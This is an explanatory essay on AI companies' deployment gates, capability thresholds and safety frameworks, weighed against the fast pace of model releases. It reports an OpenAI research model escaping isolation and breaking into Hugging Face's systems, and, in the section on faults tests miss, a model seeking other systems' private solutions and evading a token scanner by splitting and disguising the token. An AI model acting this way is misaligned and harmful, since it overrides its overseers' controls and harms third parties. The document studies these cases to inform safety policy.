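# Can AI companies hold back models at capability thresholds while rivals keep releasing?

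## How a deployment gate works, and how fast models are released

A deployment gate is a rule that an AI company may not release a model that has reached a set level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, until stated safeguards are in place. The company sets the threshold in advance, usually for one kind of harm, such as help with making a biological weapon. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk, such as filtering harmful requests, monitoring users, and protecting the model against theft. A gate is one kind of if-then commitment, a promise of the form "if a model can do X, then we will do Y before going further". Companies publish these commitments in a safety framework, where they also explain how they test models and who makes the decisions.

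Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published its framework in September 2023, followed by OpenAI (2023), the maker of ChatGPT, that December and Google's AI laboratory in May 2024, according to the dates in Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework*. Other companies copied the idea, but not all of its parts. In the comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve companies' policies have provisions on accountability, but only eight of those twelve set conditions for halting development.

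A gate has little effect on a company while its models are well below the threshold. It becomes a commercial problem when a finished model crosses the threshold before the safeguards are ready, because rivals release new models every few weeks or months and customers may not wait. People disagree about whether a company can keep its promise at that point. Some think it should bind itself early, before revenue is at stake, while others think frequent small releases teach more about safety than waiting does. Some doubt that one company's waiting achieves anything if its rivals carry on, and some expect any company to rewrite a rule it wrote for itself.

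### From training to general release

A company first pretrains a model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. In later training, the company uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for useful answers and finished tasks, and teaches it to refuse some requests. Engineers can repeat this later training many times on the same pretrained model. The company's staff then start using the model in their work (internal deployment). The company may then release the model to approved users only (restricted release) and finally to any customer (general release).

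OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) groups these steps into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model moves from one stage to the next only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. During research, the model stays in an isolated environment with no internet connection, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document. OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring at this stage because it does not yet trust training alone to make a model behave. OpenAI describes internal deployment as a large jump in risk because the model can then reach the internet, the staff's Slack messages and the company's source code. Before internal deployment, OpenAI tests how the model behaves and how easily people can monitor it, and installs the same filters against cyberattacks and biological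 misuse that the public version will have.

External deployment involves more tests, a published report on the results and, for the most capable models, trials by outside parties. It can also be limited to certain users. OpenAI, for example, offers its strongest abilities in cyber defence and the life sciences only to users it has vetted, through programmes named Daybreak and Rosalind. A restricted release lets a company put a model to some use, and presumably earn money from it, while withholding it from general release.

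A gate can be placed at any of these transitions, and its position determines what it can prevent. A gate before general release guards against misuse by customers, but it cannot prevent a model from doing damage while still in the laboratory or stop a thief from copying its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In July 2026 an OpenAI research model escaped its isolation during a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had no plans to release that model, as 日本時事新聞 reported, so a gate at release would never have applied to it.

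Since then the argument has shifted towards earlier gates. Britain's state testing body, the AI Security Institute, wrote in October in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge during development. A fortnight earlier, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had gone further. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most advanced). OpenAI was still writing the framework that would make this a rule.

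### One gate, step by step

OpenAI's lower threshold for biological weapons is a convenient example because the company spells out most of its parts. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, who wants to create a known biological or chemical threat. A model reaches the threshold, which OpenAI calls High, if it gives that person meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 could have given. The fixed year matters because, if OpenAI compared each model with the one before it, small improvements could add up to a large one without any single model seeming to add much. The framework is concerned with severe harm, which means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

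The company then tests the model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 companion document written to meet Californian and European law, describes the procedure and uses the same definition for the second of its three tiers of biological risk. Staff first decide which scores would suggest that the model may have reached the threshold. They then run quick proxy tests, since nobody can safely check whether a novice ends up with a weapon. A low score helps rule out that the model has reached the threshold, but a high score doesn't prove that it has, so OpenAI can then turn to slower and more expensive evidence, such as experts who try to extract dangerous help from the model, or studies by third parties. It treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because users may later find ways to get more out of it.

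The finding is a judgement based on all of this evidence, not on any single score. When OpenAI cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it has sometimes treated the model as having crossed it. OpenAI used that wording about the cyber abilities of its forthcoming Astra model in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026). This approach is cautious, but it also lets the people weighing the evidence decide when the gate closes.

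A High finding in biology brings two requirements. OpenAI must protect the model against theft to a stated standard, and it must have safeguards against misuse, also to a stated standard, before external deployment. Anthropic (2026) keeps online its October 2024 plan for comparable protections, which gives a concrete picture of them. The plan has four layers:

- Access controls decide who gets which version. The public gets the standard safeguards, and Anthropic can loosen them for a partner after checking both the partner and the purpose.
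- Classifiers, which are separate AI models, read each request and each answer in real time. They update their score as the answer appears, so the system can step in before it is complete.
- Slower monitoring looks again afterwards. A cheap model scans the traffic and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one.
- A response team handles jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards, by retraining the classifiers against each new one.

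The plan for protecting the weights includes approval by several people before anyone gets access, and then only for a limited time.

At OpenAI, an internal group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the result. Outside experts can supply evidence and advice, but they do not have a vote under this procedure.

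If the safeguards are not ready, OpenAI does not deploy the model until added measures reduce the remaining risk to a level it accepts. The company fits its safeguards to how it distributes a model. A release to a few hundred vetted laboratories needs less protection than a release to everyone, so a company under pressure may be able to limit who gets the model instead of delaying the release.

### Where the three companies put their gates

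OpenAI's second threshold, Critical, is the clearest case of a gate that applies before release. A model reaches Critical in biology if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole engineering or synthesis of a threat without human help once connected to laboratory tools. High requires safeguards before deployment, while Critical also requires them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. The company says it will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The same rule applies to Critical abilities in cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI first gave a model this designation on 1 September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity.

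The requirements at High vary somewhat by capability too. For cyber abilities, OpenAI also requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use, while for self-improvement it requires only protection against theft. All of this comes from the April 2025 version of the framework, which OpenAI was still applying in September 2026. That August, OpenAI had said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework to cover training as well as deployment.

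Anthropic organises its safeguards by AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-2 safeguards are for models that have not reached a dangerous threshold. ASL-3 safeguards are stronger, and include both deployment measures (the filters and monitoring described above) and security measures that protect the weights. Until 2026, a model that crossed a threshold needed the next level of safeguards. Anthropic now uses the labels only for protections it already has. For more capable models, it found listing required controls in advance too rigid, so it asks instead for a strong argument that the risk is low.

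The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 3.4 (2026), took effect on 8 July, a few months after the policy was completely rewritten. It separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. A higher threshold covers new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model reaches it when a well-funded team could use the model in place of a specialist it would otherwise have to recruit from the few hundred in the world. Anthropic recommends that the industry protect such models even against well-resourced attackers, but promises that its own protections will be at least as strong as ASL-3 and cover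 more kinds of use.

Anthropic's firm promises to delay are narrower and apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those able to automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. It will hold such a model back if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has made a strong case for safety and Anthropic has not yet matched them. In other situations, it says it would strongly consider a pause, which is a much weaker commitment than a gate.

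Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Version 3.1, dated 17 April, added Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but less than severe. The biological Critical Capability Level covers help to people with low to medium resources that would add to the expected harm on a severe scale. Google also sets an earlier alert threshold, which a model should trigger before it reaches the critical level. Google releases a model past the critical level to external users only after a review has found the remaining risk acceptable, based on a safety case, which is a structured argument that the model is safe enough to deploy. For biological misuse, Google requires this review only before external deployment, so internal use and further training can go ahead without it if the weights are adequately secure. For models that can accelerate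 AI research, high-risk internal uses need a review too.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Lower biological threshold | Significant help to people with basic technical training | Meaningful help to novices with known threats | Help to people with low to medium resources, adding harm on a severe scale |
| Needed for general release | ASL-3 protections, as a company plan | Misuse and security safeguards at the High standard | A safety case and an acceptable remaining risk |
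| Can the rule stop development? | Yes, for highly capable models in two competitive situations | Yes, at Critical | Only if security is inadequate |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Leadership, on advice from the Safety Advisory Group | "The appropriate governance function" |

Google's entry in the last row is the company's own wording, and its framework does not say which people it refers to. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the governance section thin for a document that still depends on internal judgement. Anthropic is more specific. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve if the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models pose anyway.

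All three companies can take rivals' actions into account. Google may count it in a model's favour that equally capable models with weaker safeguards are already public. OpenAI has the earliest gate of the three on paper. According to the news report *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*, it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection.

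The companies do not run the full procedure for every release. Google fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external release and repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version's capabilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier conclusion. Anthropic publishes a general risk report every three to six months, with a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. OpenAI uses quick automated tests for routine releases and periodically checks those tests with deeper studies. The companies therefore release many new versions partly on the basis of findings about older ones. This is reasonable when the changes are small, and it is the only way to keep releasing models at the present pace.

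### The pace of releases

Anthropic made Claude Sonnet 5.5, a model for everyday office work and programming, generally available on 28 September 2026, according to *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级* (吕, 2026), published by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Five days earlier, Yicai had reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both launched new models on the same day, with price cuts of up to 50 per cent. OpenAI's list of *Safety* posts dates its announcement of GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model for security work, to 5 November, 38 days after Sonnet 5.5's release.

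The gaps of 5 and 38 days are only a rough measure, because these models do different jobs, and a specialised security model does not compete directly with a general assistant. But all of these launches came from two companies, and including launches from other companies could only shorten the gaps.

The interval between versions of one model was also short, at least as planned. OpenAI set out its safeguards for releasing Astra on 1 September and intended to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but dropped the plan over poor results in safety tests. At most 60 days would have separated the two releases. By comparison, a full generation of progress, from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, took about twenty weeks at 2024 speed, based on OpenAI's definition of its Critical threshold for self-improvement, where it gave four weeks as a fifth of that time. The comparison is loose because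 a step from 6 to 6.1 is presumably smaller than a generation, though customers see a new model either way.

Companies can release models faster partly because they no longer depend as much on pretraining. They used to get a better model mainly by pretraining a new one. Now they can also improve an existing pretrained model with another round of reinforcement learning and sell the result as a new version. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it could develop and release better models more often than ever because advances in reasoning unlocked new abilities with less training. Companies can also reuse safeguards, as Anthropic did when it gave Sonnet 5.5 cybersecurity protections first built for stronger models. The long delay at a gate therefore falls on the first model to cross a threshold, and later models can reuse much of the work.

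AI systems also do a growing share of the development work. OpenAI's employees write code with Codex, the company's own assistant, and 吕 reported that the use of AI in research was shortening the time between models. In September, a group of 22 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist, warned that each model could speed up work on its successor. If they are right, the time between releases will keep shrinking, but some of the work a gate requires, such as a laboratory study with human novices, cannot speed up nearly as much.

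The commercial reason is that customers can leave easily. Many businesses use a model over the internet, pay by the amount of text it reads and writes, and can often switch their software to another company's model with modest changes. Some will stay because of contracts or because they have tuned their systems to one model, but a rival's launch gives the rest a reason to compare. When Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5, for example, it kept the old price of $2 per million tokens (fragments of words) read and $10 per million written, and claimed that the model was at least 30 per cent faster and could cut the cost of a single task by up to 30 per cent. A company that held a model back for two months that autumn would have faced several such launches before releasing its own.

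## The case for a company binding itself in advance

Advocates of deployment gates want a company to write its rules before a model exists, when it can decide how much protection a dangerous model needs without a particular launch at stake. At that point nobody can estimate what a delay would cost, because nobody knows whether the model will cross a threshold, whether its safeguards will be late, or what rivals will be selling by then. Once a finished model is waiting at a gate, everyone in the company can see the cost. Writing the rules early is a form of what economists call precommitment, in which people limit their own later choices because they expect to be under pressure.

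Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who helped draft the company's first policy, explained in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) why companies might agree to bind themselves in advance. The strictest conditions apply only to future models, and companies and governments are more willing to give up value they might have later than value they already have. If a company sees a one-in-ten chance that its next model will need a delay costing $100 million, agreeing to the rule in advance costs it $10 million on average. If the model does cross the threshold, obeying the rule costs the full $100 million. The company is therefore more likely to accept the rule early, but once the threshold is crossed, it has a much stronger reason to break the rule than it once had to refuse it. Breaking the promise has to carry some penalty, which for a voluntary policy is mostly bad publicity.

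A week after Anthropic published its policy, METR made the general case for such policies in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). METR, then named ARC Evals, is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It wanted each company to state which abilities it could handle safely with its current protections, how it would test for more dangerous ones, and whether it was prepared to pause if protections fell behind. METR thought people who disagreed about the danger could support the same policy. Those who expected catastrophic abilities soon would expect the policy to take effect soon, while those who thought the worry premature would expect to lose little beyond the cost of testing.

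Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on if-then commitments, developed the idea in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). His main example is a model that can stand in for an expert adviser on weapons. The model reaches the threshold if it gives an attacker a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 per cent, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The attacker has a college education but no deep expertise, and has perhaps $50,000 and six months. A company may release such a model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined attacker from getting the advice, and it must store the model where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. If it can't do both, it should not deploy the model or even keep a copy. A company that expects to build such a model in, say, two years knows how long it has to develop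 filters and secure the weights.

METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, and Karnofsky wrote that in the long run they should not be expected to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. Both proposed an exception for a company whose less careful rivals were pulling ahead. Under METR's version, the company would have to tell its staff, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe.

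When Anthropic replaced its original policy in February 2026, it described the four ways it had hoped that policy would work. The policy would push Anthropic's staff to finish safeguards in time. Other companies would introduce similar policies. A model that reached a threshold would give the industry and governments a shared warning, backed by test results. By the time the necessary protections became too demanding for one company, governments would see the danger and help put those protections in place.

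### Pressure to finish the safeguards

The first route depends on tying safety work to the product schedule. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, Amodei (2023), who runs Anthropic, described how the company did this. He spent 10 to 20 per cent of his time on the policy for three months, and a co-founder spent half of theirs. He advised other companies to turn the policy into product and research requirements, so that missing a safety deadline would directly affect whether they could train models and ship products on time. Anthropic's teams for security, misuse and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of being ready.

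Anthropic considers this approach a success. To meet its ASL-3 standard, which it first applied in May 2025, it developed increasingly accurate classifiers to block help with chemical and biological weapons. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the pressure worked. Karnofsky, who had by then joined Anthropic and led the rewriting of its policy, believes the company would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks on these topics without something very like the policy.

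Part of the reason is that researchers prioritized the classifiers, but he puts more weight on coordination. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the systems that serve customers and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure partners selling the model on other platforms ran the same protections. Many of these people were busy with other work and had their own views about what was dangerous. A published goal that the leadership backed gave them a reason to cooperate.

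The results were weaker elsewhere. The policy led Anthropic to put more effort into protecting its model weights, especially by limiting how fast data could leave its systems, but Karnofsky worries that this drew attention away from ordinary security improvements. Many people understood the policy to require protection against state-backed attacks at the level above ASL-3. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this in time without a long pause, and staff did not work towards it with the same urgency. He felt enormous pressure to find that models had not reached the threshold, though he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. He concluded that a public target works best when it is ambitious but achievable.

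This evidence comes from people who wrote and ran the policy, and we can't compare Anthropic with a version of itself that had no such policy. The evidence also supports something weaker than precommitment. Karnofsky thinks most of the pressure came from everyone knowing the company had publicly declared a goal, and much less from the threat that it would stop training or releasing models. He says a substantial voluntary pause was never a core aim. Hubinger, by contrast, had presented these policies as a way to pause, with the conditions for stopping and restarting written in advance. If Karnofsky is right, a public deadline could produce much of the same safety work without a rule that blocks training or release, but it would not keep a dangerous model off the market when the deadline passed.

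### How recruits and customers spread a practice

Amodei calls the second route a "race to the top", in which companies compete to have better safety practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he explains how he thinks this happens. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and many chose it because of one responsible practice or another. When a candidate accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was the reason. Those companies, he writes, almost always become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

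The mechanism is plausible because AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers, and a rival that loses several of them has a reason to remove the cause. But Amodei's account gives no numbers, and X could be anything from a research programme to a release rule. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also suggested in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise X because they think they should, which would mislead rivals about how much it matters to recruits. He still thinks the effects are usually good.

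Recruits can most easily reward what they can see, such as published research or a working filter. A gate that has never delayed a release gives them little to judge. Customers who value careful testing may still want the new model this month. So the mechanism will probably spread visible, low-effort practices more easily than a willingness to delay. Karnofsky has moved towards a similar view. He used to expect companies to compete over the wording of their policies, and now expects a few committed companies to do good work and the others to match the visible parts of it.

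Amodei also admits that while a leading company has more influence over its rivals' practices, being ahead accelerates the field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's strategy draws rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as a race towards better safety, and he considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate. His objection is strongest against trying to stay ahead, because, as Amodei concedes, a company can influence others to some extent without being in the lead.

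Imitation can also lower standards. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a March 2026 analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund note that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. They worry that these companies will use its 2026 revision as an excuse to weaken their own promises. But in that revision Anthropic also pledges to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they work better and can adopt them at comparable cost.

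### Did rivals copy the gate or the document?

OpenAI followed Anthropic's policy with its own after three months, and Google did so after eight. Nine more companies followed later, after governments had become involved. Amodei made a broader claim than these dates support when he said in 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, that within a few months "the other companies all followed suit".

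At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Four others joined them later. Only three of the sixteen already had detailed policies, according to the August 2024 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which METR compiles. By March 2025, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve companies with frameworks, and Williams and Freund still counted twelve a year later. The total rose by three in the first eight months and by nine in the ten months around the deadline, but did not rise in the following year, which suggests that the summit mattered a great deal.

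Even the early cases are hard to credit to Anthropic alone. METR had been consulting several parties about such policies before Anthropic published one, so OpenAI may have drawn on the same source. The British government was also advocating the idea in 2023 and put it on the programme of its summit that November. Anthropic welcomed the government's advocacy in *Responsible Capability Scaling*. OpenAI published its framework the month after the summit, and Google published its own in the same month as the Seoul summit.

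Still, the governments were spreading an idea that METR and Anthropic had already worked out in detail. The Seoul companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep the risk below them. A company that kept this promise would have a gate as well as a document. The December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records which parts each company had put in writing, shortly before Anthropic replaced its policy:

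| Company | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, xAI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Naver | No | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No | No | No |

Eight of the twelve companies with frameworks had therefore adopted both parts of a deployment gate, a threshold and a condition for holding the model back. Magic could count as a ninth, since it requires safeguards before wide release if its tests show a dangerous ability.

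The companies' conditions for release differ in strictness. Amazon says it will not deploy a model past a critical threshold until it has found and added suitable safeguards, and Meta's rule is not to release a high-risk model. For biology and chemistry, xAI accepts a model for release if the model answers fewer than one in twenty restricted questions on an internal test. An outsider could check this more easily than a judgement about acceptable risk, but it measures how often the model complies with dangerous requests and is a poor guide to how much harm its answers could do.

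Eight of the twenty companies that made the Seoul promise had not published a full framework by late 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Government pressure and Anthropic's example had not persuaded these companies to publish full frameworks, and several of them release models that compete with those subject to capability thresholds.

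Anthropic claims only that others adopted "somewhat similar standards". It adds that some companies, which it does not name, have built biological-weapons classifiers like its own. OpenAI's filters for biological misuse show that at least one direct competitor was willing to pay for a comparable safeguard, though not that it was copying Anthropic, since OpenAI's own framework also calls for such protection. Paying for a filter is easier than giving up a launch, because the company can still sell the model.

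### Shared warnings and government action

Anthropic judged that the third route had mostly failed. It had hoped that a model reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its models came close to thresholds without clear evidence that they had crossed them, and Anthropic applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. A company can choose to act on a suspicion, but a suspicion is a weak argument for asking competitors to accept the same burdens.

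Karnofsky explains that the original plan was too hopeful because it assumed a single line that companies would reach early enough to prevent serious risk, but late enough for the evidence to convince the rest of the world. He now thinks there may be a vast gap between the point where a company can no longer show that a model is safe and the point where it can show others that the model is dangerous. He sees some success in the wider aim of building agreement about risk. Companies now acknowledge greater risks as their models' test scores rise, invest more in safeguards, and publish more about how they assess those risks.

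Governments have adopted part of the idea. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all draw on the companies' frameworks, which Anthropic regards as one of its policy's successes. But Karnofsky says legislators have mainly adopted the requirement to have a policy, and have not come close to requiring particular ambitious safeguards or pauses. The European code goes further than he suggests, because companies that sign it agree to proceed with a model only if they have found its risks acceptable. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it reviews risks and safeguards when it decides whether to deploy a model.

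Karnofsky thinks legislators find it much easier to require what companies already do, because they worry about slowing the industry down. Voluntary practice therefore matters, but a promise alone can achieve only so much. Legislators can copy a filter that several companies already run and see what it costs, while an untested promise to delay a model gives them no working example and no evidence of the cost. In his 2024 primer, Karnofsky suggested that governments might be able to write regulations from proven commitments in about two years. By late 2025 they had drawn on the frameworks, but few of the commitments had been proven in the sense he meant.

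On the fourth route, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that government action had been slow and that politicians had shifted their focus to competitiveness and economic growth. Discussion of safety had made little progress at the US federal level. The government help it had hoped for was becoming more necessary, because no company could then protect its model weights from the most capable state attackers. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which expected that such protection would probably require help from national security agencies. By November, Amodei could cite a White House accord in favour of placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, but he was still asking for a law to govern how fast the companies moved.

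## The case for releasing early and often

A deployment gate works only if a company can learn enough about a model before customers use it, and those who favour rapid releases doubt that this is possible. They would rather release a slightly better model, watch what happens and use what they learn to fix the next one. OpenAI has adopted this approach as a principle and calls it iterative deployment.

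OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025, bases the principle on a belief about how AI improves. The company used to expect a sudden jump from systems that solved toy problems to one that could change the world. If that were right, developers could learn little from today's systems about the one that mattered, and could usefully practise for it only by treating each system with more caution than it seemed to need. OpenAI now expects a long series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last. In that case, a company can learn a lot about the next model's faults from the current model, but it learns less about both if it doesn't release the current one.

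OpenAI cites GPT-2, a text generator it announced in February 2019, as an example of its earlier thinking. The company feared malicious uses, so it first published only a small version, then larger ones in May and August and the full model in November. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who worked on that release, disputed the company's account, saying that GPT-2 had warranted the caution and that its release was entirely consistent with iterative deployment. He also complained, as Fortune (2025) reported, that the approach in OpenAI's new post favoured releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

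The release dates support Brundage on GPT-2. OpenAI took nine months to release all the versions and could watch people use each one before it published a larger one. So iterative deployment can be slow, and a company that believes in it still has to decide how much evidence of danger should stop a release.

### Faults that tests miss

Some of OpenAI's best evidence for learning from use comes from a model it had not released. OpenAI built the model to work alone for very long periods, and the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when the company allowed limited, monitored internal use.

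In one task, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token, a string of characters that works like a password. The model then split the token in two, disguised the pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner never detected the whole string. Earlier models had usually stopped at such barriers. OpenAI's tests, which were written for shorter tasks, had not captured this behaviour.

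OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks and added a monitor that follows the whole task and can pause it. Then it replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention.

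Faults can also stay hidden after release. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Finding this out required comparing its predictions with what happened to patients. A doctor using the tool on one patient at a time might never have noticed, so a company that wants to learn from a release also has to fund such comparisons.

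Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at a conference in November that confronting reality was the only way OpenAI knew to make the technology safe, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese report based on *New York Times* coverage. He described the break-ins by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face and elsewhere as lessons. But the victims had not agreed to take part in an experiment, and the attack on Hugging Face did not come from a released model.

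### Time to adapt

OpenAI also argues that releasing AI in small steps lets people get used to it and discover its risks while the risks are still manageable. A school that has dealt with a weak essay-writing program, for example, is better prepared for a strong one.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, make a related argument for resilience, which means limiting the damage AI can do, regardless of who built it, through measures such as faster software repairs and checks on synthetic DNA orders. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that do not depend on every model being well behaved or kept from people who would misuse it. They also expect the speed of AI's transformation of society to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast models improve. They consider resilience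 the most neglected defence and want it to become central.

This is an argument for preparing society, not for releasing models faster. The three researchers accept that slowing change can provide valuable time. If organisations change slowly, a new model every few weeks may give them more to adapt to without giving them more time. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) finds this problem in American critical infrastructure, where AI adoption is outpacing the ability to protect against its risks.

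The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thinks the gaps between releases used to automatically give researchers time to study a new model's abilities and design better tests, and give others time to strengthen their computer systems. He expects much of that time to disappear if AI takes over AI research, because improvements that once took three to six months would arrive at least every 24 hours. That is a forecast, but the argument for releasing in small steps already depends on having enough time between them.

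### Tools for defenders

A model that can find security flaws can help defenders repair them or help attackers break in. OpenAI found that Astra, with the right tools and access, could discover unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Withholding such a model from defenders leaves them exposed if attackers will soon have a comparable one from another source. Hammond worries that defenders have little time before open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, match Anthropic's Mythos.

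But giving both sides the model on the same day may favour the attacker. An attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a repair and get it to everyone who runs the software, which can take weeks. The argument therefore supports a head start for defenders more than immediate general release. OpenAI planned something close to this for Astra, releasing it broadly but at first limiting its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

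### What a delay costs the public

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman point to AI's help with scientific discovery, new businesses and treatments for disease. Delaying a release postpones such benefits. *Sam Altman Says the World Is Going to Have to Suffer* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Altman as saying in October that the "world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". He meant harms including misuse, scams and hacks, according to *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks* (Revell, 2026). He did not extend this to catastrophic risks, according to *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

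Most people accept this kind of trade for cars and medicines. But to make it with a new model, a company has to know before release whether the model could cause a catastrophe or only a tolerable number of scams. Capability thresholds are meant for making that judgment, so Altman's position needs something like a pre-release check for the worst harms.

How much customers lose from a delay also depends on what they already have. If a new model is delayed by two months, they can keep using the previous one, so they miss only the improvements. When companies release models in small steps, customers will often lose little, even if the company that waits loses many sales to a rival. They lose much more when the delayed model is the first that can do something valuable, such as help find a treatment that no earlier model could have found.

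### The gap between companies and the public

OpenAI and Anthropic both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). For example, one of Anthropic's mathematicians proved the Riemann hypothesis with a research version of Claude that customers could not buy. The public saw the proof, which solved a problem about prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than 150 years.

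Staff can also run models for much longer than most customers can afford. *The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) describes an Anthropic research run that used 31 million tokens in about 36 hours. Parekh estimates that a $200-a-month subscription, used to its limit, would provide about 3 million in the same time. This compares one unusually large job with a subscriber's average allowance, but it helps explain why staff and customers may disagree about what AI can do.

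A wide gap between companies' internal and public models leaves voters, employers and legislators basing decisions on outdated systems. It also concentrates power in the companies. OpenAI (2026) lists democratization as the first of its five principles, and Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* describes control over who gets access to frontier models as a new form of power. Hammond thinks new models may soon be private by default. He extrapolated the recent trend in releases to roughly one frontier model a day by January 2027, and doubted that companies would release them that often.

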